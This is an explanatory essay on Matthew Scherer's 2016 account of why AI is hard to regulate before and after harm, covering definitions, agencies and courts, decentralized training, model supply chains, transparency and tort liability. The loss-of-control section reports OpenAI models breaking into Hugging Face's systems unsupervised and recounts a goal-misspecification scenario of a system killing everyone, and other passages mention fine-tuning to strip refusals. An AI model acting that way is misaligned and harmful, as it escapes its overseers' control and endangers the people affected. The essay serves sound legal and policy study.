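# Scherer's ex ante and ex post problems in regulating artificial intelligence

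## Scherer's article and the choice between acting before and after harm

Scherer's ex ante and ex post problems are obstacles to the legal control of artificial intelligence (AI). The ex ante problems make it hard for regulators to act before an AI system causes harm, while the ex post problems make it hard for courts to compensate victims and deter carelessness afterwards. The American lawyer Matthew Scherer described both groups in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). To get round them, he proposed a national agency that would certify AI systems as safe, with lighter liability for makers of certified systems.

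Scherer was a practising attorney at a law firm in Portland, Oregon, when he wrote the article. *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?* (Conn, 2016) reports that he took up the subject after Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak publicly warned about the technology. He was struck that industry leaders were raising the alarm. Scherer dated his draft 30 May 2015 and posted it the next day on SSRN, an online repository for working papers. The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the article in spring 2016.

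Scherer found very little AI law in the United States. A few states had passed statutes on self-driving cars and drones, but hardly any other rules dealt with AI as such, and virtually no court had decided who should pay when an AI system injures someone. Scherer called this a "regulatory vacuum", which is slightly too strong, because AI companies already had the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A decade later the gap has narrowed, though unevenly. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes the first major batch of injury suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, but still calls the advance regulation of those models "anemic".

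### Rules beforehand, lawsuits afterwards

Lawyers use *ex ante* for rules that act before harm occurs and *ex post* for legal action after it has occurred. A restaurant owner faces both. The city requires her to have a licence before she opens, and an inspector checks that her cold store is cold. These are ex ante measures, meant to prevent illness. If a diner still gets food poisoning, he can sue her for his medical bills and lost wages, which is ex post regulation. The court deals only with his case, but the prospect of paying damages gives every other owner in town a reason to check the refrigerator.

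In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors that should decide between regulating before harm and imposing liability after it: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Regulators who know little about a risk will set poor rules. Firms that expect to escape suit, or to go bankrupt before paying, will take too little care. Since each method fails for a different reason, Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. If Scherer is right, AI creates problems for both methods, because regulators know less than developers do and victims may find nobody whom a court will hold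 responsible.

The division into before and after is also a little coarse for software. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, add a stage in between, after a firm has trained a model but before the firm uses it. For example, a regulator could test a lender's automated credit policy before any borrower is harmed. The regulator would then judge only what the lender controlled, whereas a regulator who waits to count defaults may punish the lender for a bad economy. No one can inspect a human loan officer's future judgment in this way. Testing may be expensive, as Gillis and colleagues admit, so a regulator short of money might still prefer to count defaults. In Scherer's scheme such a test is ex ante, because no harm has yet occurred.

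### Public risk and the forms of liability

Scherer took the idea of "public risk" from the legal scholar Peter Huber, who used the term in 1985 for threats to health or safety that producers create centrally or in bulk, that spread widely, and that the people exposed can neither fully understand nor control. Huber's generation was thinking of nuclear plants, pollution and mass-produced goods. A homeowner can decide whether to climb a rickety ladder but has no say over a nuclear reactor upwind. Scherer thought AI systems would almost certainly create many public risks.

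In a 2018 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta with the same title as the article, Scherer explained why he did not expect private arrangements to manage the risks of AI adequately. Producers of a new technology know far more about its risks than their customers do, and customers tend to switch producers only after something has gone wrong. Insurers have no past data for pricing a new risk. Industry standards let companies decide how much danger the public should bear, and a company that dislikes a standard can leave the body that sets it. Scherer saw some value in insurance and self-regulation but thought government was still needed.

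Scherer's ex post remedies come from tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation. Its default rule is negligence, under which a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A diner with food poisoning would need evidence of carelessness, such as the cook leaving the chicken out overnight. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even after taking every proper precaution. Courts apply one form of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas, and say courts are hesitant to add to the list.

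Joint and several liability determines who pays when several parties are liable for the same harm. If the farm, the wholesaler and the restaurant are all liable for the bad chicken, the diner may collect his entire damages from the wholesaler alone, and the wholesaler must then pursue the other two for their shares. If the farm has gone bankrupt, the wholesaler, not the diner, bears the loss of the farm's share. The rule matters for AI because so many firms may contribute to one system.

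### Eight problems

Scherer sorted the difficulties into a problem of definition, two problems that arise after harm (foreseeability and control) and four that arise during development. The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, a commentary on the draft that the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, also carried, divided control in two and so counted eight:

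- the definitional problem: experts do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" means;
- the foreseeability problem: a system may cause harm that its makers could not have predicted, so that courts may excuse them;
- the local control problem: the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it;
- the global control problem, which Scherer called loss of general control: no human can control the system any longer;
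- discreetness: developers can work with little visible infrastructure;
- diffuseness: people working on one component may be far apart and belong to no common organisation;
- discreteness: designers may make the components at different times and places without conscious coordination;
- opacity: a system's inner workings may be secret and resist reverse engineering.

### What counts as AI

The definitional problem comes before the others because it affects every kind of regulation. An agency needs to know which products it has authority over, and a company needs to know whether it must comply. Yet Scherer found that none of the eight definitions of AI in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook was suitable for a statute. The textbook groups these definitions under four headings: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally.

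The standard for humanlike intelligence changes as machines improve. People once took chess as a mark of intelligence, but when a computer beat the world's best player in 1997, many decided that chess did not require it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Danaher adds that chess computers do not play as people do, so a test of human likeness would exclude some very capable machines, possibly the ones that pose the largest public risk.

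McCarthy preferred to define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. Scherer objected that this replaces one obscure word with another. In ordinary speech a goal is an intention, and whether a machine can intend anything is a metaphysical question. If a goal is instead any end that someone can state precisely, a simple stamping machine qualifies as intelligent, since its end is to stamp. Scherer also objected to defining intelligence by rational action. That definition includes the computer opponent in a video game, which needs no regulation, and excludes a system whose irrational behaviour makes it hard to predict and therefore dangerous.

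Scherer gave up searching for a definition of AI and, for the purposes of his article, used the term to mean machines that can do tasks we would say require intelligence if a human did them. He called this "blissfully circular", and it is circular because it leaves "intelligence" unexplained. It is also open to McCarthy's complaint that once machines do a task routinely, people may stop saying it takes intelligence.

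How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Danaher pointed out that legislatures regulate "energy", "medicine" and "transport" without defining any of them precisely. A regulator needs a definition that covers most of the worrying cases, not the necessary and sufficient conditions a philosopher would want. Danaher would have the legislature write a vague, over-inclusive definition and let the regulator decide what deserves scrutiny. Scherer had already conceded much of this, remarking that imprecise terms are hardly a challenge unique to AI.

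Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission who answered Scherer at the Atlanta event, suggested avoiding the question in the near term by asking what a system does. In a case from 2000, the defendant sold software that told customers when to buy and sell futures contracts, which made him a commodity trading adviser, subject to the rules for that trade. Nobody had to decide whether the program was intelligent. This approach works well wherever a regulated trade already exists. It helps less with a foundation model, which may both give investment tips and write software, and whose maker is in neither trade. On the whole, Danaher's argument is more convincing. Vagueness makes borderline cases expensive to litigate, but it has not stopped legislatures from regulating in other fields.

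### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer believed that no earlier scholar had asked which branch of government is best equipped to deal with AI, and he spent the middle third of his article on that question.

Elected legislatures have the strongest claim to speak for the public, so Scherer wanted them to settle questions of value, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether there are military or police tasks that humans should never hand to a machine. But legislators lack knowledge. They learn about a technology from lobbyists and from committee hearings, which few members attend, and they have little time for either. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and similar calls, about twice the time party leaders expected them to spend on either committee hearings and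 floor votes or meeting constituents. Legislatures can make up for their lack of knowledge by delegating to an expert body. They can set its goal, and cut its budget or withdraw its powers if it does badly.

Scherer had national legislatures in mind, reasoning that AI research moves so easily that a single state could regulate only a small part of it. But among the American measures that Ramakrishnan lists, the enacted statutes come from California and New York, while the federal bill is only a proposal.

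Unlike a legislature, an agency can employ people who work on one industry full time. It can investigate on its own initiative and issue standards before anyone is injured. But Scherer saw that these advantages shrink when a technology is young. The only people who understand it may be the ones building it, and private firms will outbid the government for them. The dominant approach to AI had also changed repeatedly over six decades, so specialists hired for their knowledge of current methods might be poorly placed to judge the next ones. Ex ante regulation can also come too late, because a US federal agency must prepare an analysis of a proposed rule, obtain approval from a White House office and invite public comment. By the time the rule takes effect, the product may already have caused harm or become obsolete.

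Agency heads are also unelected, which gives them some independence from political pressure but distances them from the public. In a second post, *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Danaher (2015) doubted that this protects agencies much, since politicians still oversee them, lobbyists still visit them, and staff move back and forth between regulator and industry.

Courts work best when judging a single past event. Each side can compel the other to hand over documents, so a lawsuit may reveal design decisions that a company would never have published. Scherer had spent four years as a judicial clerk and said he was fond of courts, but he thought them badly suited to guiding a new technology. They can act only after an injury has occurred and someone has sued. A ruling in one state also does not bind the courts of another, so companies may wait years to learn whether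 AI counts as a product or a service. That classification can determine whether strict liability or negligence applies.

Juries also hear one-sided evidence, with detail about the feature that hurt the plaintiff and almost nothing about the people the same technology helped. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, which may draw them to self-driving cars even if some less visible system is more dangerous. A party with money can find an expert to testify to nearly anything. Scherer, following Huber, thought that judges and juries also overrate unfamiliar hazards. Danaher observed that anyone who believes AI's risks are enormous might welcome that bias.

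Van der Merwe and colleagues view the courts more favorably than Scherer does. A judge can decide what reasonable care required in a particular case without first updating a rulebook, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts in many states than to capture one agency. But they agree with Scherer that courts are slow. A final judgment can take several years or even decades, and most viable claims settle first, without setting a precedent. If they had to choose, they too would probably prefer administrative regulation to tort law.

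Scherer proposed that the legislature state the purposes of AI regulation, an agency decide what the rules should contain, and courts allocate responsibility when a system had caused harm. Much the same division could describe the regulation of drugs or aircraft, as Danaher half concedes when he finds nothing too dramatic in the legislature's role. The agency has the most demanding job. It is the only one of the three that could act both early and with expert knowledge, but only if its staff could find the AI projects that mattered and understand them.

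## Why AI development is hard to regulate in advance

Scherer identified four ex ante problems that make AI projects hard to find, control and understand. He traced them to how people carry out AI research rather than to AI itself, and acknowledged that other information technologies share them to some degree.

### Discreetness

Scherer called AI development discreet because it needs little visible infrastructure. This makes projects hard to inspect, since an agency may not know they exist. Older industrial dangers were easier to find. A nuclear power station or a large chemical works costs so much that only governments and big corporations can build one, and its operators have to work on site, so inspectors knew whom to deal with and where. In 2009 the law professor John McGinnis wrote that institutions "no richer than colleges" were doing AI research. Scherer thought this overstated the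 resources required, since anyone with an ordinary computer and an internet connection could contribute from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station.

Cheap infrastructure also makes it easy for firms to leave a country. Scherer argued that if a country's rules became too intrusive, even a large firm could move its AI work abroad, and that many firms probably would, given the competitive advantage at stake.

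Scherer conceded that people who developed AI in garages would not necessarily make the important advances. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years, and IBM, Facebook and Microsoft all had large AI projects of their own. Scherer thought a developer's size would matter most if computing power proved crucial. He cited an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly 30 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015. Governments, state-owned enterprises, research institutions and large corporations ran most of the top machines. If that continued, national governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build advanced AI for many years.

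The comparison with the brain is loose, because nobody knows how much computing power a machine needs to match one. But computing power did turn out to be crucial for frontier models, the most capable of their day. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the computing hardware at the largest data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The next two sites, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, stood at about 946 and 824 megawatts. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

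Epoch AI's staff find these sites through company announcements and news reports, then study building permits and satellite photographs. They sometimes estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. They reckon that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If a private research group can do this from public evidence, a government agency with the power to demand documents can surely do better.

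Locating a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, and one site may handle many jobs at once. Epoch AI warns that it easily misses sites below 100 megawatts. A lot of computing power is also outside the largest sites, each of which held less than 2% of the world's AI chip capacity in late 2025.

The threat to move abroad looks weaker than it did in 2016, because the infrastructure is now large and expensive. A company can fly its researchers abroad in a day, but Microsoft's largest planned data centre site, in Wisconsin, will not be complete until 2028, and a replacement overseas would presumably take years too. Firms can still build their next data centre in a country with looser rules, or rent one there.

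The size of a team has become a poor clue to what it can build. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a single researcher at the startup Mirendil built a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The project took three and a half months and cost under $10 million, and AI agents wrote more than 99% of the code. On some measures the model came close to well-known ones such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. An agency that watched for large teams would have missed it. Ten million dollars is far more than a student in a dorm room could raise, but many small companies could raise that much.

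### Diffuseness

AI projects may have no one who answers to regulators for all the contributors, as a chemical company answers for its workers. Scherer's example of this diffuseness was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that volunteers maintain on a public website. By April 2015 they had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On 2 April, nine users made nineteen changes, and Scherer could locate six of them, in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Contributors to such a project may have no contract with one another and may hide their real names, and a country that restricts its own citizens may barely slow the work.

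In his IEET commentary, Danaher ranked diffuseness and opacity as the most serious of the four problems. Addressing diffuseness would require governments to coordinate worldwide, and he had little confidence that they would, given their record on climate change and nuclear proliferation.

Scherer replied, as he had for discreetness, that large organisations would probably do most of the important work. His example of the scikit-learn volunteers leaves out training. The volunteers were editing code, which takes almost no computing power, whereas training a large model takes a great deal. The chips used for training normally have to exchange results at every step over very fast connections, so developers have put them in one building. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this has made training an attractive target for regulators, because a single large data centre is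 easy to detect and few companies own one.

New methods have loosened that constraint. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that strangers trained together over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained a full copy of the model alone for about 20 minutes, then uploaded a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. A scoring program tested whether each summary improved the model's predictions and selected up to 20 of the best. Everyone averaged those into their own copy and started again. Each exchange took about 70 seconds.

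Anyone with the hardware could join or leave at any time. At least 70 participants contributed, but Lidin and colleagues cannot give an exact number, because they could see only account numbers on a blockchain, and those accounts can change hands. This is a clear example of what Scherer had in mind. The model performed respectably, but only by the standards of 2023. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for a model of similar size that Meta had trained conventionally and released that year.

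The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. *Agora* (2026) describes a Pluralis Research project that used equipment closer to what someone might have in a dorm room. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model. It had only 8.6 billion parameters, and the network got 63% as much training out of its computing power as a conventional data centre would have.

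Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines how far decentralized training is from the frontier. As of December 2025, the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading model such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change that, because its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had already counted. This estimate uses the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each word fragment of training text.

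The gap between internet training and frontier training is closing. Internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, the two would meet in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will meet this decade. The techniques would probably work at frontier scale, but volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak speed have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, in about 100 days. Even so, any rule that depends on monitoring large data centres will miss every model below a certain size, and that size is rising quickly.

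### Discreteness

The similar-sounding problem of discreteness concerns an AI system's parts rather than the people who build it. A developer may assemble a system from several open-source libraries, and the volunteers who wrote them could not have known who would use them. Developers also buy commercial off-the-shelf components, which save money but give the buyer no control over how the vendor made them. Scherer thought that few AI systems, if any, contained only their developer's own code. A regulator who examined each component separately could miss a danger that arises only when somebody combines them, which may happen years after a component's designer has moved on to other work.

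Scherer answered that this problem is old. Carmakers have long bought parts from many companies, and courts have established how to divide liability when several are defective. That is a reasonable answer for courts, although the number of contributors may still complicate compensation. It is much less helpful to an agency trying to act before anyone is hurt. A carmaker also chooses its suppliers and tells them what it needs, whereas someone who publishes a free software library may never hear from the people who build on it.

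Since 2016 the parts have come to include entire trained models. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, that is, train it further on new examples, instead of starting from nothing. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, which then listed 1.86 million. They based the trees on the parent model that each uploader had declared. One version of IBM's Granite model had 146 descendants over five generations. Some other families ran to nearly 40 generations.

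Documentation tends to shrink as models are adapted. When Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with the models derived from them, the derived model's documentation was on average about half as long. About 15% of the derived models they could compare had a different licence from the parent, usually a looser one, and in some cases the change seems to have broken the parent's terms. A regulator who traces a finished product back to its origins will therefore have less documentation to work with, and it will be less reliable. Testing the parent model is not enough either, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and may make a safe model unsafe. Many uploaders declare no parent model, so the real family trees are probably larger than the published ones.

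Developers take these models from the website and build them into working software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) confirmed 124,278 complete chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. The chains involved 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. This is also an undercount, because the researchers dropped every model whose training data they could not identify.

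Scherer described discreteness most accurately of the four features, and if anything he underestimated it. But he did not foresee how much model sharing would go through a single website, Hugging Face. An agency cannot visit everyone who fine-tunes a model, but it can require Hugging Face to collect better records or take down a dangerous model. Uploaders could then move to another site, but they would lose some of their audience.

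### Opacity

Scherer expected AI systems to be far less transparent than cars. A car has about 30,000 parts, but many people understand how they work together, including the companies that make the parts and the mechanics who repair the car. With an AI system, both customers and the firms that build on it or resell it might miss a design defect. An agency would then have to rely on the developer's assurance that the system was safe.

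Scherer attributed the difficulty mostly to vendors keeping their code secret for commercial reasons, which the law can address. He suggested that legislatures either require companies to publish the code and specifications of any AI system they sell or reward openness with tax breaks or lighter liability.

So far companies have kept most of their secrets. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, such as where they got their training data and how much computing power they used. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have. Six of them, including Google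 and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates the decline in transparency. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the organisers replaced some indicators and raised the standard for others. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

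Letting people download a model does not make a company transparent either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both allow downloads but scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. The Marin project has gone further still. In September 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), it began training a model of that size in public, with its code, experiments and training logs open to anyone. (A private foundation donated the computing power, which rather supports Scherer's point about who can afford it.)

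Even complete openness would leave a difficulty that Scherer barely discussed. Danaher noticed it when he distinguished proprietary secrecy from systems that are inherently hard to reverse engineer. Programmers write conventional software as instructions that other programmers can read. In a trained network, the training process sets the parameters, and few of them have a function that anyone can identify. An inspector could read every line of Marin's code and every entry in its logs without learning whether the finished model would, for example, help a user make a poison.

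The inspector has to run the model to find that out. Gillis and colleagues proposed this kind of test for a lender's credit policy, but testers can only try the situations they think of. Drug regulators have a similar problem, yet they approve some medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that the medicines help more than they harm. The difficulty of interpreting a network is therefore a reason to test it thoroughly, and hardly a reason to give up on ex ante regulation. Secrecy may be the more damaging kind of opacity in practice, since an agency cannot test a model that the developer will not hand over.

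### Building a model and changing one

Scherer wrote about AI development as one activity, but it has since split into two. Training a frontier model takes a rich company and a data centre visible in satellite photographs, while modifying an existing model takes far less. Many developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model, including to remove the refusals its maker trained into it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found from Hugging Face's records that the median model downloaded in 2025 had about 406 million parameters, which is small enough for a good home computer to handle.

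In the same records, companies made the models behind 69% of downloads in the years up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share from individuals with no declared organisation rose from about 17% to 39%. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than a fifth of recent downloads. This work has all four of Scherer's features, since the developers need little equipment, work far apart, start from parts that strangers made, and often explain little about the result.

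Whether this is dangerous depends on how capable the available models are. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Open models trailed closed ones by about four months. A regulator who supervised only the leading closed developers could therefore expect people it could not find to be able to download models with similar abilities about four months later.

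The companies that release the strongest open models are easy to identify, so a regulator could in principle step in before release, but many of these companies are based abroad. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models less than a year old, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%. Scherer worried that American firms would move their work overseas to escape American rules. No firm had to move for this problem to arise, because American users can download a Chinese model within hours, and no agency can recall the copies afterward.

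## Why liability after harm may fail

When regulators miss a danger, its victims have to rely on the courts. Scherer doubted that ordinary tort law would always help them, because an autonomous system may do something its makers could not foresee, or something that nobody can stop in time.

### Unforeseen behaviour

Negligence law holds people liable only for injuries that are closely enough linked to their carelessness. Lawyers call this link proximate cause, and courts usually test it by asking what a reasonable person could have foreseen. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, a summary that many courts follow, gives the example of a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a child. He is liable if the gun goes off, but not if the child drops it on her toe, because a broken toe is not the danger that made it careless to hand over the gun.

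Scherer feared that a court might treat an AI system's experiences after it is sold as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier actor of liability. Suppose a company sells a delivery robot that learns better routes as it works. The robot starts taking a short cut through a hospital's ambulance bay, where it holds up an ambulance, and the patient dies. Its behaviour came partly from its design and partly from what it met on the streets, which even the most careful maker could not control or predict. The court might therefore excuse the maker, even if the maker's carelessness contributed to the death. The family cannot sue the robot, which has no money and no legal standing. If the maker is excused and the shop that ran the robot was careful, nobody has to compensate the family.

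Scherer gave two examples of machines that surprised people. Chess programs sometimes play moves that contradict the basic principles of human strategy. The other example was C-Path, a machine-learning program used to analyse tissue from breast cancer patients. Pathologists had suspected that examining the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, along with the cancer cells might help them predict how a patient would fare. C-Path's analysis showed that the stroma was a better predictor than the cancer cells. Scherer attributed such results not to creativity but to a computer's ability to check far more possibilities than a person can, without being limited by human habits. People short of time settle for the first answer that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing".

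Neither example involved any harm, and Scherer conceded that a chess program making an odd move is still only playing chess. The examples also fit the idea of a superseding cause poorly. C-Path's finding came from data its developers gave it, not from anything that happened after a sale. Most surprises in today's chatbots have a similar origin, since their makers normally fix the parameters before release, and a company can hardly describe its own training run as a later event. The argument for a superseding cause is stronger when someone else has changed the system, for example by fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals. Even then, a court could find that the maker should have expected the change, since people do this routinely.

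Developers also want their systems to find solutions they did not think of themselves. A chess program that considered only its programmers' favourite moves would play no better than they do, and a robot that never found a new route would not be worth the extra money. Scherer pointed out that a maker may therefore intend unforeseen behaviour in general without intending the particular act that hurts someone. Wanting such behaviour is not negligence, although it may seem fair to make a company pay for harm done by a machine whose ingenuity it advertises. The patient's family would still have to name a precaution that a reasonable maker would have taken, such as a map of places where the robot must not stop, and show that the maker ought to have thought of it.

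Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. In a footnote, Scherer quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote that some kind of injury is foreseeable whenever anyone introduces a new technology, but that how and when it occurs may not be foreseeable to each possible defendant. This remark supports both sides. It is foreseeable that a delivery robot will get in somebody's way, but not that it will block a particular ambulance on a particular evening. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, which helps victims. If the robot took an unexpected short cut and knocked down a pedestrian, the maker's failure to foresee the route would hardly matter. On the website Lawfare, van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company already owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at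 risk, so a frontier developer that is negligent in building, storing or releasing a system may have to pay for physical harm.

In his IEET commentary, Danaher suspected that the foreseeability problem was not particularly serious, because legislatures or courts could extend other forms of liability to AI, such as strict liability and vicarious liability. Under vicarious liability, one person answers for another's wrong, so an employer pays when its van driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making a delivery, whether or not it could have foreseen the accident. Both forms would need some adaptation. Vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by a person, and a robot is not a person. Strict liability for products still requires a defect. It also requires proximate cause, so a judge could find that something the robot learned later had relieved its maker of liability.

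Scherer acknowledged that courts have always adjusted their rules on causation as technology changed, and he described the foreseeability problem as a gap in current law that lawmakers could fill. He seems right, and it looks more like a problem for people injured in the years before the rules settle than a lasting obstacle to compensation.

### Many contributors and hidden defects

The same features of AI development that hinder regulation in advance also make it hard to decide whom to blame after harm occurs. A court may hesitate to find that the designer of an old component could have foreseen the harm, or to blame a user who could not have seen the defect. Balkin thought it could be "fiendishly difficult" to assign responsibility for a bug that emerged from successive changes to a program by many people.

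Scherer cited an aviation case, *Ferguson v. Bombardier*, that shows how hidden defects can make a lawsuit harder to win. The plaintiffs blamed a plane crash on a faulty autopilot, while the defendants said the operators had loaded the plane improperly. The trial judge excluded one of the plaintiffs' witnesses because the testimony fitted both explanations equally well. An appeal court upheld that ruling in 2007. A person injured by a system with a dozen suppliers may face just as many alternative explanations.

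Courts can sometimes establish fault without finding the defect. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from the event itself, without examining the car's data, because it is clear what the car should have done. This would work less well for a program that recommends the wrong treatment for a very sick patient, since such patients often get worse even when nobody has made a mistake.

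Having many contributors may cause more problems for the defendants than for the victim. Experts consulted for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected that victims could sue several companies over one incident and that those companies could then sue one another. Under joint and several liability, the victim needs to prove the case against only one company that can pay. Proving that case is still the main difficulty, and hidden defects add to it.

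### Loss of control

People can lose what Scherer called local control of an AI system without losing general control. If a thief hacks a delivery robot and drives it away, its owner can no longer steer it, but the thief can.

Scherer listed several possible causes of a loss of control besides a break-in. A corrupted file or damaged sensor may make the system malfunction, or the system may act faster than people can respond. Flawed programming interested him most, because the loss of control may follow directly from a deliberate design choice. He took an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which programmers tell a system to minimise human suffering. Because people will always find some way to suffer, the system's best solution is to kill everyone. Such a machine need not be malicious, and it might fully understand what its programmers meant, but they have not built it to act on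 that understanding. If it can also learn and adapt, they may find it hard to regain control.

Scherer added that a loss of general control would not necessarily be dangerous if the system's objectives matched the public's. But such a match is difficult to ensure when nobody can define human values precisely.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that the Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes. It regained most of the loss within the next twenty minutes. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in one futures market, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Scherer observed that stock trades can at least in theory be reversed, but the actions of AI systems in other industries may not be reversible.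 The pause also offers modest support for ex ante regulation, because a safeguard installed in advance acted faster than any trader could have.

A more recent loss of local control came in July 2026. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems without direction from any OpenAI employee, and that no employee knew about it for several days.

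Damages are a reasonable remedy for a cancelled trade or a broken window, but a poor one for a death and no remedy at all for a disaster that leaves no working court to hear the claim. The prospect of paying should make companies more careful, though less so where the damages would exceed everything they own. Courts also refine their rules over many cases, and there may be no second case after a catastrophe. Scherer concluded that if AI systems capable of catastrophe proved more than a theoretical possibility, ex ante action would be necessary to keep them under human control, aligned with the public interest, or both. He also noted that development is no harder to regulate just because the finished system is hard to control.

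Danaher agreed that control was a real problem. He liked that Scherer's version did not depend on superintelligence, because a much less able system can do serious damage if nobody can stop it. The control problem is the more persuasive half of the ex post argument, because better liability rules can fill a gap in compensation but cannot undo irreversible harm.

### What claimants must prove

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida came close to addressing the foreseeability question. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app before he died by suicide in February 2024. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true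 and decide only whether they could support a case.

The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. The judge relied on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others owes a duty of care, and found that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. This is the broad reading of Balkin's remark. To establish a duty, Garcia did not need to show that anyone had foreseen the particular conversations. But the case was a weak test of Scherer's fear, because Garcia alleged that Google's employees had foreseen the danger and warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

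The judge also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. On the design claims, she could rely on strict liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Google could be liable as the maker of a component because she alleged that it had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. It would not have been enough for Google to have published similar technology that the app's maker then used, which should reassure researchers who only publish their methods.

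AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI without new doctrines. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was more cautious and warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The case ended before any court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

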